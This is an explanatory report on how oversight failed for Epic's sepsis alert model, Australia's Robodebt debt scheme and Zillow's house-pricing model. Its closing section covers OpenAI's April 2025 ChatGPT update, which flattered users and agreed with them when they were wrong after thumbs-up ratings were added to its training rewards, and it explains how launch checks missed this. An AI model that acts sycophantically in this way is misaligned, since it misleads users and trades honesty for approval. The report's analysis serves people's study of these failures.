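In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. In the three weeks before the first Covid-19 case, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) set off an alert on an average day. In the three weeks after, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) did. Alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

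Some of that jump in the percentage occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the share would have risen from 9% to 14% with no change in the number of alerts. The rest of the rise came from about 400 extra alerts a day, which must have had another cause, such as sicker patients or a disease that resembled bacterial sepsis in the data.

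The patients had certainly changed, but the study can't show whether the model had become less accurate, because it counted alerts without checking which were right. Many Covid-19 patients were dangerously ill, and an alert for one of them might have been correct by the definition of sepsis and still useless to a nurse whose sepsis routine assumed a bacterial infection. The hospital knew from its annoyed nurses that staff could not cope with the number of alerts, and somebody had the authority to turn them off, so in that respect its oversight worked.

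Nurses have less to complain about when a model gets worse more slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a different sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and then applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had with the earlier patients. No one would notice a change of that size on a shift if it were spread over nine years.

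### Did the alarm follow the doctors?

In 2024 another Michigan study examined why the model could seem accurate in one test and poor in another. The researchers used scores the system had already produced for 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis, and changed only which scores they counted. With scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, it was 53%, barely better than chance.

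Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect a serious infection, and the first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input. The model could therefore score well by detecting what the doctor had already done. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the data the model relied on "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" of sepsis.

A more innocent explanation for part of the fall is that patients are less ill before the first blood culture than after it, so any model or doctor would find them harder to tell apart. The 53% alone can't show whether the model was copying doctors or facing a harder task. In either case, a hospital that tested the alarm on whole stays would have got a good result from the hours when the alarm had little to add.

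### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted formula, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

The evaluation by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 patient encounters between 2023 and 2025 at Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had tuned the new version locally. It had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic found in its own tests. The researchers set the alert level at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that level, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original model. The new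 version also lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so its scores did not merely reflect the doctors' suspicions.

The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four sites, so it performed poorly at some hospitals and respectably at others. The bad result from 2021 therefore didn't apply to every hospital that used the model, and a hospital couldn't tell from Michigan's paper how well the model worked on its own patients. The new version has a similar but milder problem. The score at which it caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The test excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because they began in the first hour, before a blood count was available, when the model's scores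 are unreliable.

Michigan used the original version for its live alerts until it switched to the new one in November 2024, more than three years after the hospital's own researchers had published their findings. A hospital might reasonably prefer a weak alarm to none, particularly if it has built a routine around the alerts.

The new version had less favourable results at Tufts Medicine, a group of three Boston-area hospitals that ran it silently in 2024. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 stays in two ways. The usual method counts each stay once, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. By this method, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one.

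They then went through each stay hour by hour, taking the highest score of the past two hours and checking whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The AUC dropped to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The usual method ignores false alarms that occurred days before a patient developed sepsis. It also gives a higher AUC because patients without sepsis tend to go home within hours, which leaves less time for a false alarm. Ward staff have to deal with alerts as they come, so the hourly figure is closer to their experience.

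The Tufts hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients, which probably explains part of the poor result. At the four sites that had, a similar analysis with a 12-hour window gave AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85. Hospitals often reduce alert fatigue by muting further alerts for some hours after the first, as Wong and colleagues recommend, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute at Tufts, the AUC fell to 0.53. A patient who later develops sepsis has often set off a false alarm early on, and the mute can then suppress the alert that matters. Because alert fatigue and muted alerts are both dangerous, a hospital would need to test the model and its muting rule on its own patients.

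None of these studies tested whether patients were more likely to survive. An alarm's benefit depends on how staff respond as well as on its accuracy, so even a mediocre alarm may help if a team comes every time, while an accurate one does nothing if no one acts on it. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a study of a different Epic model, which predicts general deterioration. The hospital had set up the model's alerts to call the emergency team automatically. The team went out more often and fewer inpatients died. This association doesn't prove that the alerts prevented deaths, but it is some evidence that an alarm with a low hit rate can still be useful.

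### Who checks the model on their own patients?

Because results vary so much between sites, each hospital has reason to check how the model performs on its own patients. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed 2,425 American hospitals' answers to a national survey for 2023, as McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy locally and 44% had checked for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients than for others.

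Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than those that took one from their records supplier. For patients, testing a supplier's model matters more, because it has usually been trained on other hospitals' patients. Hospitals with more money also did more testing. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the reasons Nong's team suggested for why others did less testing: cost, a shortage of technical skill, no financial reward, an underestimate of the possible harm, and a belief that nobody required it.

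The share of hospitals that checked the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025). Fewer hospitals, 58.1%, monitored all or most of their models after launch. About 20% monitored some of their models, and 18% said they did not know whether they did.

These are hospitals' self-reports, usually from the head of IT, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a year-long silent trial to an afternoon reviewing the supplier's slides. Some clinicians are much more pessimistic. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an August 2026 overview for doctors, says that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. Both accounts can be right if many hospitals do some evaluation after launch but few do it regularly or well.

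Three-quarters of the hospitals in the 2024 survey also named more than one body as accountable for evaluating their models. Sharing the task may bring in more expertise, or it may lead each committee to assume that another has reviewed the cases the model missed.

Meanwhile, the number of systems to check keeps growing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that by 2025, 70% of hospitals used AI to predict risks for inpatients and 73% used it to write up clinical encounters from recordings. Hospitals can compare a sepsis score with what later happened to the patient, but to check a written note, someone has to remember the conversation or listen to the recording.

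## Robodebt, where expansion removed the human check

Robodebt was a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A computer compared what people had reported earning with what their employers had told the tax office, and the government demanded money back where the two did not match. The computer applied a fixed rule rather than one learned from data, so Robodebt was not AI in the current sense. This report includes it because the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry that heard 115 witnesses, documented how accountability failed as the scheme grew. The department that ran Robodebt could usually check whether a debt was correct by asking an employer for payslips, whereas hospitals often struggle to tell whether a sepsis alert was right.

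### How averaging created a debt

Australian law based a person's benefit on what they earned each fortnight. The tax records did not show fortnightly earnings, because an employer reported one total for a period that could be as long as a year. To get a fortnightly figure, the system divided the total evenly across the period.

Suppose a person earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, at $2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefit for the second half. They correctly report no income for those 13 fortnights. The system spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights and treats the person as having earned $1,000 in each. To keep the sums simple, say the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. On an income of $1,000 the person would be due only $50, so the system finds an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in all, even though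 the person owes nothing. The government could add a 10% penalty.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Many people on benefits do not, because irregular work is often why they need the money. In 2014, before the scheme began, the department compared averaged debts with debts calculated by hand and found that just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure counts any difference, even one dollar, so it does not show how large the differences were. Still, it gave the department a strong reason to measure the errors before launch.

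### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had matched its records with tax data for years, but it had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. The Royal Commission described the old process in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Each year compliance officers took about 20,000 files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply details. They seldom averaged income, and when they did, the person had usually agreed that their income had been steady.

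By 2014 the compliance branch was under pressure to do more reviews, and the government wanted savings. Officials proposed reviewing 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, more than 14 times as many as the old process had covered in the same period. The 2015 budget included $1.7 billion in expected savings over five years from a package of welfare measures, mostly from this one. Later budgets added more years of tax data, and the planned savings eventually reached $4.77 billion. The Royal Commission pointed out that officers had probably already recovered most of the money owed for the first three years, because they had picked the most promising files.

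The savings depended on handling most cases online, with as little staff time as possible. Under the new process, officers therefore no longer read the file, spoke with the recipient or contacted the employer. Staff also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

In May and June 2015 the department ran a pilot in which staff tried the process by hand on 1,000 people and then on another 1,600. About 60% did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. This revealed a serious fault, because it meant that most debts in the full scheme could rest on averaging alone. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, but according to an email that November, it would not go to her. The Royal Commission could not establish why. Campbell might have preferred to hear the results orally, or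 her staff might have been afraid to give her bad news.

A manual version of the scheme began in July 2015. The online system opened to limited numbers a year later, and the last stage of that trial involved about 1,000 people. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files its officers used to review in a year. Nobody had properly evaluated the pilot or the manual version, and the department had put off testing the screens with users until 2017. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name.

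The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. But the pilot and the manual version, both run by staff, had already raised debts from tax data when people did not answer. In early 2017, after a public outcry, the department put back a manual step before the system could calculate an averaged debt. Over the next three financial years, it still used averaging in 52% to 66% of debt calculations. An officer who applies the same formula to the same annual total will get the same false debt. The old process had protected people by requiring an officer to find out what they had actually earned, and putting a person back into the process did not restore that duty.

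### When silence counted as owing money

Robodebt required people to show that they did not owe money, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger was not ready to fly. Previously, the department had to establish that a person owed money. It was often impossible for people to disprove a debt. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although it had told people on its website that they needed to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked.

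Anyone who did not answer could receive an averaged debt. So could people who did answer, because many correctly confirmed their annual total without being warned that the system would spread it across the year. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Treating a failure to reply as a debt also made the scheme look more accurate than it was. The department reported that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, which the department denied. The 80% was the bigger problem, because it included people who had not replied. If 100 letters went to people who owed nothing, 60 of them did not reply, as in the pilot, and averaging gave each of those 60 a debt, the scheme would seem to have been right 60% of the time when it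 was wrong about all 100. The fewer people replied, the more accurate it would have looked. To measure the real error rate, the department could have drawn a random sample of debts and used its legal power to obtain the payslips from employers.

### Who was warned

In late 2014 Human Services described its idea to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law. In-house lawyers there gave the first warning, advising that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation because entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 Human Services told Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, that the plan would need a change in the law. He agreed that the departments should develop the plan along with the necessary changes.

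Less than two weeks later, Human Services had a budget version of the proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March, apparently without the legal advice. Social Services could have objected, because it had received the new text and its own lawyers had given the warning. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the department, testified that she had not known in 2015 that averaging would go ahead. The Royal Commission accepted this, but concluded that she had refrained from enquiring too closely because the minister wanted the proposal to proceed.

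Colleen Taylor, a front-line compliance officer, worried that the process did not collect the information needed to work out a debt properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor, a help desk for compliance staff and two managers above them. After Campbell emailed all staff in January 2017 to assure them that the department had not changed how it assessed income, Taylor wrote to her directly. The Royal Commission found that Campbell did not engage with Taylor's concerns. The Canberra Times reported that Taylor was one of several public servants who testified that nobody had taken their warnings seriously. Johnson (2023) describes anonymous submissions in which other staff said that they and their managers had known the debt recovery was illegal. Those submissions came years later and are hard to check, but Taylor gave her warnings at the time. She was free to raise the problem, but nobody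 she told had both the will and the power to stop the scheme.

The public also complained, and in December 2016 and January 2017 the media reported many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom first heard of them from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, wrote to Alan Tudge, the human services minister, identifying averaging as a cause. Tudge dealt with some practical faults but kept averaging and the reversed burden of proof. He also used information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

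Complaints are an imperfect way to monitor a debt collection system. Some will come from people who do owe money, and people who never saw a letter could not complain about it. But an agency can take 100 complaints, obtain the payslips and count how many of the debts are correct. At Michigan, nurses' complaints were enough to get the sepsis alarm paused. Human Services mostly treated complaints as a publicity problem and answered critics with standard lines about how little had changed.

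Recipients could also challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He directed Human Services to recalculate the debt in that case from fortnightly pay records. A department lawyer reviewed the decision and found no legal error or grounds for appeal. By May the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, had a summary of this and similar cases.

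Human Services then followed the tribunal's directions in individual cases only as far as was convenient and kept averaging other people's incomes. It argued that it could reject the tribunal's reasoning because not every member shared it. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so recipients were unlikely to learn that others had won on the same point. An appeal could have settled the question for everyone. In 2018 a department lawyer noted that one such appeal would make the illegality issue public, and Social Services discontinued it.

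The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, was better placed to stop the scheme because he could examine all of it. He opened an investigation in January 2017. Social Services then obtained new in-house advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, and sent him that advice but not the 2014 advice. When his office pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but said, falsely, that Human Services had since adjusted the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many technical problems but was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". This assurance was weak because, for people who had not replied, the available information was often the annual total that caused the error.

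The investigation did more harm than no investigation would have, because ministers and officials cited its report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. When a later Ombudsman planned to discuss the legal question in a 2019 follow-up report, Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell at Human Services, persuaded him to take that part out.

Outside reviewers had little effect either. In *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, The Mandarin reports that the government's Digital Transformation Agency had four days for a review that should have taken four weeks, and that the agency warned against presenting its work as an endorsement. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the firm's bill but neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it.

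Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services recalculated the first one's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's most authoritative legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. The government stopped raising debts on averaging alone that November, almost five years after its own lawyers had first questioned the practice. Staff could only report a problem and the tribunal could only correct one debt at a time, but the court could have ruled publicly on the method behind all the debts. The government had been advised that it would probably lose.

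### Refunds and settlements

In 2020 the government agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people, almost $2,000 each on average, and to write off another $1.75 billion in debts. The later government that set up the inquiry put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The refund figure leaves out people who had not yet paid anything, which may explain much of the difference.

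The scheme also lost money. The Royal Commission estimated that it saved $406 million up to 2021–22, less than a tenth of the target, and cost $971 million to run, suspend and unwind.

The government settled a first class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. A further settlement, the largest in Australian history, won court approval in June 2026 and took the total cost to the government past $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In September 2026 Parliament passed a law that exempted the payments from tax and benefit income tests. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the law would cover about 125,000 people. The case was not quite over, because the class action's funder had gone to an appeals court over its own payout,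 according to Caulfield (2026) in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

### What ministers and officials said in their defence

Income averaging predated Robodebt and was legitimate when other evidence showed a steady income. The old process used it sparingly and with such evidence, while Robodebt used it on a massive scale without any. The most common defence was that nothing had changed. Two of the officials who designed the scheme said averaging had always been part of how the department calculated debts, and Morrison testified that he had been told it was an established practice. The Royal Commission rejected Morrison's account of what he had been told as untrue.

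Campbell accepted that the proposal was likely to mislead the Cabinet but called her failure to correct it an oversight. The Royal Commission did not believe that someone of her experience could have missed the problem, and concluded that she had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Tudge believed that a Cabinet decision bound him to carry out the scheme. Stuart Robert, the minister when the scheme ended, had publicly quoted accuracy figures that the Royal Commission said he knew could not be right. He argued that ministers had a duty to defend government programmes. After the inquiry, the Goulburn Post quoted him describing himself as the minister who had "worked hard to get the legal advice and close down" the scheme.

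Several people said they had relied on somebody else's assurances, and by 2018 those assurances were circular. Michael Keenan, then the human services minister, relied on the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman had given substantial weight to a letter in which Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, stated that the scheme met its legal requirements. Pratt had signed what his staff drafted without checking it. His department then cited the Ombudsman's report, including Pratt's own statement, to defend the scheme. The division of work made this easier. Human Services ran the system, Social Services was responsible for the law, and the tax office supplied the data. In submissions to the inquiry, the government argued that the tax office did not have to be certain how Human Services used the data.

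Divided responsibility does not explain everything, though. Vaughan found people at NASA following procedure, whereas the Royal Commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. If some officials were concealing the problem, clearer job descriptions would not have been enough to expose it. Someone outside the two departments would have needed the original legal advice and the authority to act on it.

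The Royal Commission referred six people, including Morrison and Campbell, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. The NACC reopened the matter after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 proposal, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct as the law defines it. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because their key admissions to its investigators were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

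## Zillow's house-buying model under pressure to grow

Zillow, an American property website, used a model to buy houses with its own money. Unlike Robodebt, where other people paid for the system's mistakes, Zillow eventually took the losses itself. This gave the company a strong reason to check its prices carefully, yet in 2021 it overpaid for thousands of houses before it stopped buying.

### How Zillow Offers set a price

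Zillow is best known for the Zestimate, its automatic estimate of the current value of more than 100 million American homes. In April 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought houses from their owners, renovated them and resold them. *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in a later shareholder lawsuit, describes how the company set its offers. When an owner requested an offer, a pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate. Other models then predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Richard Barton, Zillow's co-founder and chief executive, later said that the company needed to forecast prices accurately three to six months ahead.

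The service reached the Raleigh area of North Carolina in October 2018, according to WRAL TechWire, and operated in dozens of markets by November 2021. When Barton returned as chief executive in February 2019, he set a target of buying and selling 5,000 houses a month.

Zillow wanted to buy and resell many houses at a small profit on each, because it had large costs to spread across them and owners would go elsewhere if its offers were too low. Zillow (2021) reported in its results for the third quarter of 2021 that its homes division had lost $539 million before tax since January. About $118 million of that was lost in the first half of the year, when house prices were still rising fast.

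### When a profit was a warning

Zillow aimed to finish within 2% of breaking even on each house, but in the second quarter of 2021 it made about 5.8%. Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, told investors that a good part of this came from rising house prices. Investors welcomed the higher margin, but to anyone monitoring the model it was a sign that offers had been too low. Shareholders who later sued said Zillow was also missing its purchase targets and losing homeowners to rivals such as Opendoor, which low offers would explain.

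Zillow changed its pricing several times that year. In February it began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets, which removed the pricing expert from that step. In June it updated the Zestimate to follow the market more quickly. The shareholders alleged that it also ran a programme called Project Ketchup, meant to help it catch up with its competitors. They said that under this programme managers added "overlays" that pushed offers well above the prices suggested by the algorithm and the company's pricing analysts.

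The shareholders' figures for the overlays vary. Their original complaint alleged an average increase of 4% to 8% across all markets between about June and August. Their lawyers' *Brief in Opposition* (Hagens Berman, 2026) dates the programme to March and puts the overlays at up to 7%.

Robodebt removed the officer's judgment from the process, whereas at Zillow, if the shareholders are right, managers overrode the model a great deal. Those overrides would not count as oversight, because the managers were trying to buy more houses and had no better evidence of what each house was worth.

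### What a slightly high offer costs

Suppose a house will bring in $300,000 after repairs, interest and resale costs. A company that wants a 2% margin should pay $294,000 and make $6,000. If it overpays by 4% of the house's value, or $12,000, it pays $306,000 and loses $6,000. At Barton's target of 5,000 houses a month, it would have bought 15,000 houses after three months, when the first ones might be ready to resell, and would already be committed to losing $90 million.

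A model can cause such losses even if its errors average zero. Homeowners know about problems such as a damp basement and may have offers from other buyers, so they are more likely to accept a price that is too high than one that is too low. The offers they accept are therefore worse for the company, on average, than all the offers it makes, an effect economists call adverse selection.

In an invented example, a company makes offers on 300 houses, each worth $300,000 after costs. It aims to offer 2% less than that, but its model values a third of the houses 5% too low, a third correctly and a third 5% too high. The second column shows what might happen if managers then add 4% of the house's value to every offer.

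| | Model's own offers | Offers with 4% added |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted where the model was 5% too low | 10 | 25 |
| Accepted where the model was right | 30 | 55 |
| Accepted where the model was 5% too high | 60 | 80 |
| Houses bought | 100 | 160 |
| Average overpayment | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Total loss | $150,000 | $1,785,000 |

The model's average error across all 300 houses is zero, but the company overpays by 2.5% on the houses it buys, which is more than its 2% margin. With the extra 4%, it buys 60% more houses and loses about 12 times as much money. Comparing the model's estimates with the value of every house would not reveal the problem, because the comparison would include the 200 houses whose owners refused.

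The acceptance rates are made up, and real ones could be more favorable to Zillow. Some owners will take a low offer to sell quickly, which weakens the effect. A pricing expert can also weaken it by learning some of what the owner knows, but Zillow gave up part of that protection when it used the Zestimate as its initial offer.

### The bill arrived in the autumn

On 5 August 2021 Zillow told investors that it had bought a record number of houses, about twice as many as in the previous quarter, and credited progress in its pricing models. The increase in purchases did not prove that the models had improved. Zillow had been offering too little, so it would have bought more houses whether its models had become more accurate or had begun to offer too much.

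As with the sepsis alarm, it took time to find out whether the model was right. By Barton's estimate of how far ahead the company had to forecast, a house bought in June would typically have resold between September and December. The healthy margin that Zillow reported in August therefore came mostly from houses it had bought under the earlier pricing. Zillow could have made a rougher check within weeks by asking its pricing experts to value a random sample of new purchases without telling them what it had paid. Although the experts could not have known future prices, they could have judged whether the company was overpaying at the time.

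Meanwhile, Zillow's stock of unsold houses grew by more than 6,600 in three months. It bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. Zillow blamed the backlog on a shortage of capacity to renovate and resell houses. The shareholders alleged that Zillow had caused much of the shortage by cutting what it paid contractors until many refused the work. Each week of delay added interest and other holding costs, and pushed sales further into a future that Zillow was already struggling to predict.

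*Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), a later ruling in the same case, describes how the news emerged. On 18 October Zillow confirmed that it had stopped agreeing to buy houses for the rest of the year, citing the renovation backlog and a shortage of labour and supplies. On 31 October analysts at KeyBanc reported that Zillow was listing many houses for less than it had paid; their figure was 66%, according to a later court filing. The next day Bloomberg reported that Zillow hoped to sell about 7,000 houses to investors for $2.8 billion.

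On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce, or some 1,600 people. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had yet to take over. According to the 2024 ruling, nearly 18,000 houses were affected. Together, the write-down and the expected loss come to up to $32,000 a house, or about 8% of the $400,000 average price implied by the Bloomberg report. The percentage is rough because the 7,000 houses in that report may have cost more or less than the rest.

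Zillow Offers' sales grew strongly right up to its closure, so a manager who judged the business by revenue would not have seen the trouble. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* noted that quarterly revenue had risen 531% in a year. The increase was so large partly because the same quarter of 2020 had been unusually weak, but over nine months the rise was still 88%.

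### What Zillow accepts and what shareholders alleged

Zillow has itself reported the purchases, the backlog, the losses and the closure, and it accepts that it changed prices by hand. In a petition to the US Supreme Court, Zillow (2026) said it had made adjustments to avoid offering owners too little while prices soared. When the market cooled in the summer of 2021, these adjustments "began to overshoot the mark", and Zillow paid more for houses than it could resell them for.

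Zillow and the shareholders disagreed about why the company raised its offers, and whether it misled investors by crediting its models without mentioning the manual changes. Zillow said the adjustments were meant to make its pricing more accurate. The shareholders, relying partly on accounts from former employees, said managers overrode the model to reach a purchase target.

The second-quarter margin offers a rough test of these accounts. If Zillow had paid 4% more for the houses it resold that quarter, its margin would have fallen from 5.8% to about 1.8%, which is within its target range, so an increase of that size would have been a reasonable correction for a market that kept rising as quickly. If it had paid 8% more, it would have lost about 2% on each house even if the boom had continued. The lower end of the alleged range therefore fits Zillow's explanation, while the upper end fits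 the shareholders' better.

Internal records could show whether Zillow raised its offers to make them more accurate or to buy more houses. Increases meant to improve accuracy should have followed measured errors, varied between cities and shrunk as the market cooled. If managers were trying to buy more houses, the increases should have been larger when purchases were further below target. The shareholders' claim that offers rose across all markets suggests the second explanation, but a national boom could also have justified raising offers everywhere.

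No trial has tested the evidence. When the district court let most of the case proceed in December 2022, it had to assume that the shareholders' factual allegations were true. In 2024 it allowed them to sue as a group, and an appeals court, the Ninth Circuit (2025), upheld that decision. Bishop (2026) reported in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* that the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's challenge in October 2026.

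On 28 October 2026, about three weeks after the Supreme Court's decision, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the class action. The company did not admit wrongdoing, and insurance will cover about $48 million, according to *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026). The settlement still needs a judge's approval. If it is approved, there will probably never be a verdict on why Zillow raised its offers.

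### Were prices simply too hard to forecast?

Barton said Zillow was closing the business because it could not predict prices to "a level of accuracy that makes this a safe business to be in". He said the observed error had reached 7% in some cases. Zillow had been wrong in both directions, earning too much in the spring and paying too much in the summer. A company can overpay even if prices don't fall. If it expects a house to gain 6% before resale and the house gains only 1%, it has overpaid by about 5%.

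The shareholders' lawyers pointed out that 7% was also about the size of the largest overlays. This suggests that the overlays may have caused the errors but does not show that they did, since the model could have been 7% off in one city while managers added 7% in another. Public figures do not show how much of the loss Zillow would still have made if it had used the model's own prices.

It is hard to blame the market alone for Zillow's losses in 2021, because rival buyers faced the same slowdown. If nobody could forecast prices well enough that summer, those companies should have been in similar trouble. According to Hagens Berman, they declared that they were still open for business when Zillow stopped buying. Neither of the two main rivals, Opendoor and Offerpad, reported a write-down close to Zillow's that autumn.

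But the rivals had not solved the forecasting problem either. Both lost heavily in 2022, when mortgage rates rose and house prices fell. Barton may have been right that the business was too risky for Zillow, even if the company made its own losses worse by raising offers. A fairer comparison would use houses that the three companies bought in the same city and month, and would account for how long each took to resell them. Zillow could have checked the effect of its higher offers by keeping a random group at the model's original price and comparing the resale margins. The results would have taken months, so Zillow would have needed to limit its purchases in the meantime.

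## The April 2025 ChatGPT update that passed its tests

Zillow could have compared its higher offers with a random group of houses priced the old way. OpenAI ran that kind of comparison, called an A/B test, before it updated ChatGPT in April 2025. It gave some users the new version, kept others on the old one, and compared how the two groups responded. Users preferred the new version. OpenAI finished releasing it to everyone on a Friday, but began withdrawing it the following Monday because it flattered people and agreed with them even when they were wrong.

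Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that pursues human approval single-mindedly, often through overly flattering or agreeable answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a mild example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. A user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI said the update could also fuel people's anger and urge them to act on impulse.

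### Four checks before launch

A week after the release, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the company tests updates. ChatGPT's default model at the time was GPT-4o, which had received five major updates in a year. Each update went through four kinds of check.

Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality, without real users. In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced testers talk to the model and judge whether it behaves well. Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, mostly cover direct harm by a malicious user and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI runs small A/B tests last and scores them on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

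OpenAI also measured whether models made things up or deceived people, but it used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. The checks that could formally block a launch were therefore aimed mainly at users with bad intentions, and a model that was too agreeable to ordinary users could pass them all.

### How approval gained weight in training

OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

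The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

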